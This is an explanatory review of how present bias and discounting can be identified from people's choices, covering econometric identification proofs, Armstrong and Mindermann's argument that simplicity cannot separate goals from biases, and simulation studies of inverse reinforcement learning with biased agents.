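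*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) sets the reward for each action to the log of the probability that the person takes it. Every state then has a value of zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the log of 1 is 0. Since every state is worth the same, the future never affects a choice, and the discount function makes no difference. Any softmax behaviour therefore fits rewards of this form under any discounting, including the time-consistent kind.

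Van der Laan and colleagues prove that when an exponential discounter's γ is known, these rewards give the correct difference in value between any two policies in the observed environment. But the rewards are the same whatever γ is, so an observer who supplies the wrong γ may rank the policies wrongly and can't detect the mistake from the data. Van der Laan and colleagues treat γ as known because identifying it requires further assumptions or other sources of information.

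### Changing the future but not the present

To learn about discounting, the observer needs a change in the person's future payoffs that leaves the present ones the same. Suppose that exercising costs c now and pays b = 10 next period, and that not exercising pays nothing. Someone who exercises 12 percent of the time must value exercising at −2. Every value of βδ fits this behavior if c = 10βδ + 2. For example, the cost could be 8 with βδ = 0.6, or 11.5 with βδ = 0.95. If the benefit rises to 12 and the cost stays the same, different values of βδ predict different rates of exercise.

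| | βδ = 0.6, c = 8 | βδ = 0.95, c = 11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of 10 | −8 + 6 = −2: exercises 12% of the time | −11.5 + 9.5 = −2: exercises 12% |
| Benefit of 12 | −8 + 7.2 = −0.8: exercises 31% | −11.5 + 11.4 = −0.1: exercises 48% |

The value of exercising rises by 2βδ whatever the cost is, so the observer can read βδ off the change in behaviour.

This works only if the cost stays the same. If the larger benefit came from harder classes that raised the cost from 11.5 to 12.2, a person with βδ = 0.95 would value exercising at −0.8, and the observer would conclude that βδ was 0.6. An *exclusion restriction* rules this out by assuming that some observed variable changes future payoffs but not the present payoff. The observer cannot test this assumption with the data in this example.

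The observer also has to know the size of the benefit in the person's own units. If the observer knows only that the benefit rose by a fifth, a rise of 1.2 in the value of exercising could mean that βδ is 0.6 and the benefit had been 10, or that βδ is 0.95 and the benefit had been about 6.3. In Abbring and colleagues' models, the observer instead infers how much a future situation is worth from what people choose once they are in it. This inference depends heavily on the assumption that the reference option has a reward of zero in every state. If people enjoy good health next year whatever they then do, the enjoyment doesn't affect their later choices, and a model with this assumption omits it. The observer may then misjudge how patient they are.

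Even a perfect experiment with b would not separate β from δ. Someone with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 behaves as the middle column describes, and so does someone with β = 1 and δ = 0.6, but only the first is liable to abandon their own plans. To distinguish them, the observer needs a payoff at least two periods away. If the benefit arrived after two periods instead of one, its weight would be βδ², which is 0.6 for the first person and 0.36 for the second.

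### Two restrictions, finitely many answers

In most problems people make further choices before the distant payoff arrives, so its weight is harder to isolate. Abbring and colleagues deal with this by comparing two states in which some option k has the same immediate reward but leads to different futures. In each state, the log of the odds of choosing k over the reference option is

immediate reward of k + βδ × (expected future value after k − expected future value after the reference option).

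Subtracting one state's equation from the other's removes the immediate reward. The observed difference in log odds then equals βδ times a difference in future values.

The future values also depend on β and δ. Abbring and colleagues show that

v_t = m_t + δ[βQ_K + (1 − β)Q̄_t]v_{t+1},

where v_t lists the value of each state at time t as an earlier self sees it, and m_t is minus the log of the probability of choosing the reference option. Q_K contains the probabilities of moving from state to state under the reference option, and Q̄_t contains the same probabilities under the person's actual mix of choices. The (1 − β) term reflects a disagreement between selves: the self who chooses at time t gives everything later an extra penalty of β, which earlier selves do not endorse when they look ahead to that choice. With β = 1 the term disappears.

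Substituting this formula into itself repeatedly until it reaches the last period leaves only β, δ and quantities the observer can measure, so each exclusion restriction becomes one polynomial equation in β and δ.

In a three-period problem, a restriction in period 2 determines the product βδ directly, just as the exercise example did. Call the product g. A restriction in period 1 then gives an equation of the form

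Ag + Bg² + Cgδ = D,

with A, B, C and D calculated from the data. Since g is already known, this has a single solution for δ as long as C is not zero, and β follows. Two restrictions in period 2 would not have been enough, because both would reveal only g.

With more periods, the equations can have higher degrees, because a restriction at time t in a problem that ends at time T gives a polynomial in g and δ of degree at most T − t. If the polynomials for times t_a and t_b share no common factor, Bézout's theorem implies that their curves cross at most (T − t_a)(T − t_b) times. This leaves at most that many possible pairs of β and δ, each with its own reward function. If the curves don't cross at any permissible values, the model is inconsistent with the data.

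A finite set can still be large. For problems without a final period, Abbring and colleagues prove that the set has at most J² members, where J is the number of states. They apply their method to household purchases of margarine in a model with 120 states, where two restrictions could leave up to 14,400 pairs of discount parameters. But the application has 3,400 pairs of states to compare, which provide far more than two restrictions, and each further restriction can only shrink the set.

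The margarine model also gives an example of a plausible exclusion restriction. How much a shopper enjoys a brand today depends on its price and on the brand they bought last, but not on what rival brands cost today. Rival prices still matter for the future, because prices persist and buying a brand now makes the shopper loyal to it later. Comparing choices at different rival prices is uninformative about a shopper who is already loyal to the brand, because their future would be the same with or without the purchase. The manuscript omits the estimates of β and δ, which have not yet been cleared for publication. An exponential model fitted to the same purchases gave a weekly discount factor of 0.41.

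The infinite-horizon result matters for repeated temptation, such as a smoker's choice every morning. In Skalse and Abate's version of that problem, a sophisticated agent sometimes has no fixed choice that agrees with its own forecast. Abbring and colleagues prove that with private shocks, a consistent strategy always exists. The shocks make the chance of giving in now vary smoothly with the chance that the person expects to give in later, so the two are equal for some forecast. They do not show that there is only one such strategy, so two people with identical preferences could behave differently because they expect different things of themselves.

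Present bias can appear in such data even though nobody in them states a plan and then abandons it. Abbring and colleagues explain how with a test. With β set to 1, one exclusion restriction determines δ, and with it the rewards. The other restriction then gives a prediction, with no free parameters left to adjust. If the prediction fails, no time-consistent person with those rewards would have made all the observed choices, and a β below 1 may account for them. But the prediction would also fail if an exclusion restriction were false. The standard reversal with $100 and $110 has the same problem, because someone who happens to be short of cash today would make the same choices without present bias.

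### Why the product is easier to estimate

In the three-period equation, outside of g, δ appears only in the term Cgδ. An error of 0.01 in D therefore shifts the estimate of δ by 0.01/(Cg), which is 0.25 when g = 0.4 and C = 0.1. C is small whenever the effects of today's choice have mostly worn off two periods later.

Abbring and colleagues simulated a case with six states, three periods, β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. Given the exact choice probabilities, their method recovered both parameters. They then drew 100 samples from a model with a million simulated people. The estimates of β and δ varied widely across samples, but their product stayed close to 0.4. When they fitted an exponential model to data from the same simulated people, they estimated a discount factor of 0.40, which equals the true value of βδ.

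This is only one simulation, and its long-run discount factor of 0.5 gives the third period little weight, which makes δ harder to estimate. But the problem is more general, because β and δ are interchangeable in most of the terms. If the margarine shoppers are like the simulated people, the exponential model's weekly factor of 0.41 might describe people who hardly care about next week, or people with a β of about 0.41 who are patient about everything beyond the present.

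These proofs require a sophisticated agent, because the observer uses later choices in the data to work out what the agent expected. A naive agent expects to make choices that never appear in the data, and the equations are no longer polynomials with known coefficients. An earlier proof by Hanming Fang and Yang Wang, which covered partly naive agents, was incorrect. Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi later established identification for partly naive agents in a three-period model under particular restrictions.

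### Rewards that never change

Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, claims the stronger result that choices determine unique values of β and δ. The agent is again sophisticated and faces a deadline. Abbring and colleagues let rewards differ from period to period, but Tsubota assumes that they stay the same, so any change in behaviour as the deadline approaches must come from having fewer periods left.

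As a simplified example, suppose someone can pay a fixed cost for exercise equipment that brings a benefit of 1 in every remaining period. The value of the future benefits depends on how many periods remain.

| Periods left | β = 0.8, δ = 0.9 | β = 0.85, δ = 0.847 | β = 1, δ = 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 1.85 | 1.61 |

The cost is the same in every period, so it cancels when the observer compares periods. Going from one remaining period to two adds βδ², and going from two to three adds βδ³. Dividing the second increase by the first gives δ. Because the benefit is known to be 1, the observer can then calculate β from either increase.

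Tsubota's proof needs several assumptions besides unchanging rewards:

- The agent knows the true probabilities of moving between states.
- The private shocks follow one particular distribution, known to the observer.
- With J states, the observer can name J − 1 pairs of options that have exactly the same immediate reward but lead to sufficiently different futures.
- The data cover at least 3J − 1 periods, which means 14 periods for five states, and behaviour varies enough over that time.

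Under these assumptions, the equations become linear in (1 − β)/β and 1/(βδ), which is why they have one solution instead of a finite set. The proof probably requires more periods than necessary, since only two numbers are unknown.

The proof has a gap, however. It treats the log of the ratio of two options' choice probabilities as the difference in their values. This is correct when both options are in the same state, but not for the comparisons across states that Tsubota also allows. For example, someone who values both options at 0 in one state and both at 5 in another will choose each option half the time in both states. The log ratio across states is then 0, although the values differ by 5.

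The conclusion may well still hold. A reward that never changes imposes exclusion restrictions between periods instead of between states, and Abbring and colleagues' method covers restrictions of that kind. Under their conditions, at most a finite number of pairs would fit.

Tsubota's simulations do not use the faulty step, because they estimate the model by maximum likelihood. They have five states, two options and 16 periods. With 10,000 simulated people, the estimates of the rewards are precise, and the average estimates of β and δ are close to the truth. But the standard error of β is 0.197 when its true value is 0.85 and 0.294 when it is 0.7, so in both cases a typical estimate from 160,000 choices would not rule out β = 1. Tsubota describes the estimator's performance as good, which is fair for the rewards but generous for present bias.

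The equipment example suggests why so much data is needed. The people in the first two columns behave identically when one period is left. When three periods are left and the cost is 1.5, they buy 61 and 59 percent of the time, respectively. An observer who knew everything else would still need about 1,500 such choices to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

### What the timing of a task can reveal

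Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show what can happen without Tsubota's assumption about the shocks. They study a person who has to complete a task, such as filing a tax return or paying a fine, before a deadline. In each period, the person learns the net benefit of doing the task now and either does it or waits. The benefits are independent draws from the same distribution. The observer knows the exact probability of completion in each period, but not the distribution of benefits.

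A time-consistent person can have a reason to leave a task until the last minute, because tomorrow may be a better day for it. Some researchers have nevertheless classified people as time-inconsistent for waiting this long. Heidhues and Strack prove that for every quasi-hyperbolic discounter, whether sophisticated, naive or time-consistent, the probability of completing a task that is still undone never falls as the deadline approaches. Conversely, they prove that for any pattern of probabilities that never falls, and any β and δ, some distribution of benefits explains the pattern exactly, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive.

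In a two-day example, someone must do a task today or tomorrow, each day's cost is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and δ is 1. A time-consistent person compares today's cost with tomorrow's average of 2, so they do the task today if the cost is 1, which happens half the time. A person with β = 0.7 behaves the same way, because tomorrow's average cost feels like 1.4. With β = 0.4 it feels like 0.8, so the person would always wait. But if the possible costs were 0.5 and 3.5, this person would also do the task today half the time, because the wider spread of costs makes up for the stronger present bias.

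The general proof is harder because changing the distribution changes the value of waiting in every period. For sophisticated agents, Heidhues and Strack turn the search for a suitable distribution into a system of linear equations. For naive agents, they rely on better prospects always making waiting look better to a person who expects to behave consistently. Better prospects don't always have this effect on sophisticated agents, who may even prefer to pay a tax on completing the task because it would stop their later selves from settling for too little. Neither method works for partly naive agents, so the theorem does not cover them.

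Their example of a parking fine shows that the problem does not require unusual distributions. The fine is due within ten days, and paying late adds $5. One person is time-consistent and the other has β = 0.7. The hassle of paying follows a log-normal distribution for both, with different parameters. The two people's chances of paying on any given day differ by less than 1 percent, and if they have not paid before the last day, each has a just over 50 percent chance of paying then.

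Assuming a standard distribution produces an estimate of β, but it may be wrong. In another example, a time-consistent person must complete a task within five periods, with benefits spread evenly between −1 and 1. In the fourth period, waiting is worth the average benefit of 0, so the person does the task half the time. In the third, waiting is worth 0.25, because the person can do the task in the fourth period if the benefit is positive and otherwise wait for the average, so the probability of doing it is 37.5 percent. Heidhues and Strack suppose that an analyst knows these probabilities exactly, along with δ and the mean and spread of the benefits, and is wrong only about the shape of the distribution. The estimate of β falls between 0.561 and 0.819, depending on whether the analyst assumes a normal, logistic or extreme value distribution, but the true value is 1. An analyst who picked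 the model with the smallest squared error would conclude that the person was naive with β = 0.817.

The normal model fits so closely that realistic data would show little sign of a problem. Tsubota's model could represent a similar task with two states, done and not done, so the two results apply to fairly similar situations. Both assume a deadline and payoffs that follow the same distribution in every period. The main difference is that Tsubota's observer knows the distribution of the shocks. In Heidhues and Strack's problem, all the evidence about β would have to come from that knowledge, and they see no convincing economic reason to assume it in most settings.

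More informative data can help. Suppose the observer also learns, in every period, how much the person would pay to have someone else complete the task immediately. Waiting for a better day is valuable only if the days differ a lot, and that value must fall quickly as the deadline approaches. It falls more slowly for a present-biased person. Heidhues and Strack use this difference to work out exactly which values of β and δ fit the data, for a sophisticated person whose utility rises in proportion to money. In the five-period example, five such observations barely narrow the range of possible values of β. Twenty periods narrow it to a small range, provided the observer already knows that δ is 1.

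In their model, someone who faces the same distribution of payoffs every day never wants an earlier deadline, however strong their present bias. This complicates attempts to detect present bias from the deadlines people choose, because students who set themselves early deadlines must either expect conditions to change or have preferences of another kind.

### When the planning method is unknown

So far the observer has not known the discount function, but has known roughly how the person turns rewards into choices. The reverse case can be much easier. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that treats the reward as known, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Researchers can then infer how servers believe the direction of a serve affects their chances, under some further assumptions about the form of those beliefs. Most decisions in life have no such score, and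 an observer may know neither the rewards nor the method of planning.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines this case in its most general form. It defines a *planner* as any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains everything about how the person makes decisions, including discounting, foresight, mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly and has to find the right pair.

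Without further assumptions, every reward function R is compatible with every policy π, because some planner ignores R and always returns π. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it means that a machine meant to act on the person's behalf cannot rule out doing badly. Whatever policy the machine follows, under some compatible reward function its shortfall from the best policy is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

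This bound comes from earlier work on corrupted rewards. It holds because if R is possible, so is −R. A policy's shortfalls under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst totals under R, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more. In the original gym problem, without discounting, the best total is 13, from exercising, and the worst is −1, from buying an unused membership, so the gap is 14. Going straight home gives 0, which falls short by 13 under R and by 1 under −R.

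Compatible pairs can disagree completely about what would be good for someone. Take the naive gym-goer without noise, who buys a membership and then goes home from the gym. All of these pairs produce that behaviour, and the last column gives the best course by the undiscounted total:

| Planner | Rewards | Best for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, hyperbolic with k = 1 | Buy −1, exercise −16, benefits 30 | Exercising |
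| Ignores the rewards | All 0 | Nothing matters |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does in each state, otherwise 0 | What they already do |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does in each state, otherwise 0 | Not buying a membership |
| Naive and hyperbolic, but pursues the opposite of its rewards | Buy 1, exercise 16, benefits −30 | What they already do |

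The third row is a noise-free relative of the log-probability rewards, which also explain any behaviour by making each choice its own reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that Occam's razor, the usual advice to prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, does not help here. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Their argument has three parts.

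For any compatible pair, a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function reproduces the policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the second, third and fourth rows each consist of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are among the simplest compatible pairs.

Reversing the signs of both parts of a pair also takes only a few lines, so the reasonable pair in the first row and its mirror image in the last row must be almost equally complex. An observer therefore cannot use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or wants its opposite and consistently acts against that desire.

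The remaining part, that the reasonable pair is substantially more complex than the simplest ones, is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. A reasonable account of human behaviour has to say how strong each bias is and when it applies, for instance why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The policy alone does not settle which parts of a person's behaviour count as mistakes. People disagree about this both across and within cultures, and they sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. Centuries of effort have not produced a simple rule for separating goals from errors.

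The formal results are limited because a program's length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the right pair has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their theorems to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like reversing a sign are short. That restriction seems fair, but they give no numerical limit on how long those operations can be.

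### Objections to the argument

The most serious objection is that the shortest program for a person's behaviour might well store their goals once and compute plans from them, since people pursue the same goals in thousands of different situations. The planner that ignores its official reward function would then have to contain both the real goals and the real planning method. If so, a search for the simplest explanation could find the right structure after all.

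But it would not tell the observer which part of the program to label as the reward. This is a practical difficulty for hyperbolic discounting. The gym-goer's program multiplies the benefits by 1/2 when they are one step away. An observer could attribute the 1/2 to the planner, as a bias the person would be better off without, or to the person's preferences, because the person cares less about later benefits. The program is identical in both cases, but a system acting on the person's behalf would do different things depending on which interpretation it used.

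Another objection is that people infer each other's wishes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions include beliefs about what counts as approximately rational. They hope that a few will be enough, and mention an early attempt in which an algorithm starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour.

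A third possibility is to treat biases as the best a mind with limited time and memory can do, which would strongly constrain the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this is extremely hard to carry out. They add that defining rationality by the environments in which humans evolved would require human goals to match evolution's, and human goals do not.

Quite weak assumptions exclude the strangest pairs. An observer who assumes that the planner responds to its rewards and does better than chance at obtaining them can rule out the pairs in the second, fourth and fifth rows. The third row remains, because that person is perfectly rational. To exclude it, the observer could also assume that the immediate reward for an action stays the same when its later consequences change. A person who cared only about immediate rewards would then exercise just as often when the future benefit rose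 from 10 to 12, so someone who exercises more often must be looking ahead.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that watching a person in more environments cannot replace such assumptions, since a planner that ignores its rewards can fit behaviour in any number of them. Once the assumptions are in place, though, new environments can help. The economists' proofs show that, for a quasi-hyperbolic discounter, they usually reveal only the product βδ. Identifying β and δ separately requires a payoff more than one period away, a sophisticated agent and a great deal of data.

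## Tests on simulated agents

The proofs establish which reward functions cannot be told apart by observing behaviour, but not how often an algorithm would settle on a badly wrong one. Simulations can measure this. An experimenter picks a reward function, programs an agent to pursue it with a particular bias, gives the agent's behaviour to an inference algorithm, and compares the algorithm's answer with the original reward function. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, explain that this test is hard to run on people because experimenters cannot choose a person's biases and have no independent record of the person's true rewards to check the answer against.

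Success in simulation shows only that an algorithm works on the kinds of agent the experimenter programmed. If an algorithm assumes hyperbolic discounting and is tested on an agent programmed to discount hyperbolically, the test shows whether the inference works when its assumptions are true, but not whether they are true of people.

### Inferring preferences from a walk to lunch

Evans and colleagues built an algorithm that infers an agent's preferences and biases together. Its agents walk through a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat, and they value an action a in state s at

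EU(s,a,d) = U(s,a)/(1+kd) + E[EU(s',a',d+1)].

U(s,a) is the reward for the action and d is how many steps ahead the agent is looking. The average is over the next state s' and the action a' that the agent expects to take there. The agent chooses by a softmax rule, and when it acts, d is 0.

Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict their later action a'. A naive agent applies the choice rule at delay d+1, so it expects its later self to weigh rewards as it weighs them now. A sophisticated agent applies the rule at delay 0, as its later self will when it chooses.

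Unlike Skalse and Abate's agents, both the naive and the sophisticated agents here allow for noise in their own future choices. In the gym problem from the first section, with k = 1 and a noise parameter of 1, a naive person deciding whether to buy a membership expects to exercise 88 percent of the time after buying one. A sophisticated person correctly expects 27 percent. The naive person buys 68 percent of the time and the sophisticated person 39 percent. In Skalse and Abate's model, they buy 73 and 27 percent of the time, so even a minor modelling choice about noise changes what an observer should infer from the same behaviour.

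In the lunch problem, a donut shop has one branch near the start and an identical branch on the way to a vegetarian cafe. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so food can be tempting at first and unwelcome afterwards. Suppose a donut gives 10 and then −8, the cafe gives 2 and then 6, and k is 1.

| Where the agent is | Value of donuts | Value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|
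| At the start: nearest donuts 4 steps away, cafe 7 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Passing the second branch: donuts 1 step away, cafe 3 | 2.33 | 1.70 |

A naive agent sets out for the cafe but goes into the second donut branch on the way. A sophisticated agent foresees this and looks for a route that avoids that branch. If the cafe is 9 steps from the start by this detour, it is still worth 0.75, so the agent takes the detour. At 11 steps, the cafe is worth only 0.63, so the agent goes straight to the nearer donut shop.

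An observer who saw the agent take the naive route, and knew everything except the cafe's later reward, could infer that this reward is between about 3.8 and 9.2. If it were lower, the agent would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and if it were higher, the agent would have walked past the second one.

In reality the observer knows much less. Evans and colleagues therefore ran the algorithm over every combination of values for five unknowns: the utility of each place, the agent's beliefs about which places are open, the discount parameter k, the amount of noise, and the agent's type (consistent, naive or sophisticated). The algorithm starts with all values within fixed ranges equally likely, then weights each combination by the probability that such an agent would have taken the observed route.

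The algorithm infers from the naive route alone that the agent is either very noisy or naive, assuming that the agent knows which places are open. If the agent is naive, it must value the cafe more than the donuts, but not by too much. The algorithm infers from the sophisticated route that the cafe's utility and k must balance, because an agent that preferred the cafe strongly enough could safely have walked past the donuts.

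In another test, the algorithm received data on an agent's choices at three lunches. The agent ate donuts twice, and once took the long way round to the cafe. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, in the sense that the cafe had the higher undiscounted utility. A version without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts, and it had to treat the long walk as noise.

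A probability of 0.59 is weak support. If the algorithm started at 0.5 for each place, observing three lunches multiplied the odds by only 1.4. The probability also depends on the prior assumptions, and it rose when Evans and colleagues assigned a lower prior probability to high noise. The example shows that an agent's most frequent choice need not be the one it prefers, but this agent's preference remains very uncertain.

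The routes alone do not establish that the agent is time-inconsistent. On the naive route, the agent passed up one branch of the shop and ate at a more distant one. A well-informed, consistent agent that made no errors would never do so if the branches were identical, but this agent might not have known that the nearer branch was open, or might like the second branch better. On the sophisticated route, it might have been heading for a noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the cafe. When Evans and colleagues allowed these explanations, the algorithm rated false beliefs and simple preferences as more likely than time inconsistency, because a naive or sophisticated agent takes these routes only if its utilities fall within a narrow range.

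The conclusion that the agent gave in to temptation depends on assuming that its beliefs were accurate. The list of hypotheses also excludes some ordinary explanations, such as wanting variety or a longer walk, and all the strange planners that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Human judges as a yardstick

Evans and colleagues compared their algorithm's inferences with people's judgements, not with a known reward function. They assumed that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations.

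In the first experiment, 120 participants each saw two earlier lunches that suggested the agent preferred the cafe, then one of the two routes. They knew that the agent had accurate information, and they rated four explanations for the route from 1 to 3. They rated "giving in to temptation" highest for the naive route and "avoiding temptation" highest for the sophisticated one.

The second experiment left out the earlier lunches and the assurance about the agent's knowledge. Participants, 31 for the naive route and 40 for the sophisticated one, wrote their own explanations, which the researchers sorted into categories. For each route, the algorithm and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations. False beliefs and simple preferences again ranked above time inconsistency. This suggests that people readily see temptation in these routes, but mainly when they know enough to rule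 out other explanations.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and said which place the agent preferred. The cafe got 54 percent of the answers, with a reported 95 percent margin of 7 points. The usual calculation for 50 people gives a margin of about 14 points, and 7 is roughly one standard error. With either margin, the result can't be distinguished from an even split. If participants had simply counted visits, most would have answered donuts, so the result suggests they did not, although guessing would also produce an even split.

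The similarity between 54 percent and the algorithm's 0.59 means little, because 54 percent is the share of participants who chose the cafe and 0.59 is the algorithm's confidence that the cafe is the favourite. If every participant had been 59 percent confident of that, all of them should have chosen the cafe. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

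### Assuming the wrong kind of agent

Simulations with more data and a known reward can show what happens when the observer's model is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) simulates agents whose preferences reverse because two decision systems conflict. System 1 is quick and impulsive, while system 2 deliberates and can override system 1, but with a penalty. In the main example, a donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, and a kale smoothie is worth 0 and 1. The agent maximises system 2's reward minus ψ times the system 1 reward it forgoes. The smoothie is therefore worth 1 − ψ and the donut −1, so the agent chooses the smoothie if ψ is at most 2.

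Each system discounts exponentially, but system 1 has the lower discount factor. If both snacks are n steps away, the agent chooses the smoothie when ψ is at most 2(γ₂/γ₁)ⁿ. With γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99, this limit is 2 for an immediate choice, 3.3 one step ahead and 5.4 two steps ahead. An agent with ψ = 5 therefore chooses the smoothie two steps ahead but the donut when the snacks are closer. An observer could easily mistake this reversal for a sign of hyperbolic discounting.

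Peysakhovich put agents with these values on a grid containing one donut and one smoothie, and sampled noisy routes from starting points across the grid. The agents tended to walk around the donut to reach the smoothie, but ate the donut if they started close to it. A standard IRL algorithm inferred that they liked donuts, because a rational agent with one set of values would have no other reason to eat one. A system that relied on this inference would give the agent a donut rather than nothing, which would make the agent worse off by system 2's standard. Algorithms with the correct model inferred that only system 1 liked donuts.

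Peysakhovich distinguishes two versions of the two-system model. In the naive version, system 1 expects the agent to follow its preferences from the next step on. In the sophisticated version, system 1 foresees what the agent will actually do. The sophisticated model ranked the snacks correctly even when the agent was naive, but the naive model inferred the wrong preferences when the agent was sophisticated.

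These results come from one small grid, and the algorithms were given the true discount rates. Even so, the models were hard to fit. Search methods that improve a guess step by step ended at very poor solutions, so Peysakhovich had to use a slower global search. The standard algorithm's answer is wrong only if system 2's reward is what the agent truly wants, which the study assumes even though system 1 likes donuts.

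Chan and colleagues simulated agents with a wider range of biases, and had an observer infer each agent's rewards assuming that the agent's mistakes were random. The observer often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward because it can't see the larger one further away. The observer takes this as evidence that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

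A roughly correct model of the agent's bias was often much better than assuming noise. An observer who knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength usually did better, and so did one who mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another, for instance by assuming a low discount factor when the agent ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives theoretical support for this optimism. Under certain conditions on the model of the person, improving the model always improves the inferred reward. In simulations with several biases, small errors in the model led to only small errors in the reward. These findings are compatible with Skalse and Abate's more pessimistic results on wrong discount factors, which concern the worst case.

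### Learning the planner from data

An observer might learn a model of the bias instead of choosing one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map and a set of rewards and returning a policy. The same training method can fit the network to the agent's moves when the rewards are known, or fit the rewards to those moves when the network is fixed.

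If the algorithm adjusts both freely, it meets Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an agent that avoids its rewards is as good an explanation as one that seeks them. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the agent plans in the same way in all similar tasks. They combine this with one of two further assumptions:

- The observer knows the rewards in some tasks. The algorithm trains the network on 7,000 of these, then holds it fixed while inferring the rewards in 1,000 others.
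- The agent is close to optimal. The algorithm first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 tasks with unknown rewards.

Each task was a random grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Shah and colleagues scored each algorithm by planning optimally with the rewards it inferred and measuring how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. They used twelve kinds of agent, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters with and without softmax noise.

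| Agent | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes softmax | Network learns planner, some rewards known | Network learns planner, no rewards known | Exact planner, no bias assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Sophisticated with noise | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
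| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

When some rewards were known, the algorithm did almost perfectly on noisy hyperbolic discounters. But it needed thousands of tasks in which the observer already knew what the agent wanted, and few people could supply nearly that many. For these two agents, learning the planner without known rewards worked about as well as assuming softmax noise.

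Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the bias helps, but that the benefit is smaller than the loss from the network's inaccuracy as a planner. For an optimal agent, an exact planner scored 98.1 percent and the learning algorithms scored less than 90. The table shows the same pattern for hyperbolic discounters without noise. When the agents were noisy, however, the exact planner scored less than 50 percent and the learning algorithms did far better. In these tests, failing to allow for noise lowered scores much more than failing to allow for hyperbolic discounting.

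One reason may be that an algorithm can score well on this task by identifying the best square, even if it gets most of the other rewards wrong, because an agent can walk to that square and stay there. The exact planner ignored hyperbolic discounting and still lost only about 4 percent, which suggests that temptation changed the agent's destination in few of the grids. Scores might be much lower on tasks built around temptation.

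Shah and colleagues also tried skipping the first stage, in which the network learns to imitate optimal agents. The score fell to 2.6 percent. Yet for the naive agent without noise, this version predicted 71 percent of moves in new grids with the walls rearranged, compared with 62 percent for the full version and 59 percent for the version with known rewards. It predicted the agent's behaviour best but had learned almost nothing useful about the agent's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that there must be explanations that fit an agent's behaviour but get its preferences wrong, and ordinary training seems to have found one here.

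### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

Chan and colleagues mainly asked how much a biased agent reveals about its preferences to an observer who knows the bias exactly. They found that it can reveal more than a perfectly rational agent does.

Suppose an agent can leave for a reward of 20 now or wait three steps for a reward of either 40 or 100, and an observer wants to know which of the two the later reward is. A patient exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 values the later reward at 29 or 73, so it waits in both cases and its choice doesn't show which reward is on offer. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 values it at 10 or 25, so it leaves if the reward is 40 and waits if it is 100. An observer who knows k can therefore infer the reward from a single choice.

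Chan and colleagues tested the idea in 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each with one of four possible values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watched for up to 30 steps and computed the exact probability of every candidate. Seven of the eight kinds of bias allowed better inference than full rationality did, and the exception was a distorted sensitivity to gains and losses. But the comparison used the best setting for each bias, and many other settings made inference worse.

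The same effect appeared in a driving simulator, where the observer had to decide among four candidate reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only when the reward function gave speed enough weight. Watching this driver reduced the observer's uncertainty from four equally likely candidates to the equivalent of two.

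In some environments, a rational agent's policy provably reveals nothing about the reward, while some biased agent's policy identifies it completely. The policy of an agent with softmax noise can also identify the reward completely, because how often the agent makes mistakes depends on how much better one option is than another.

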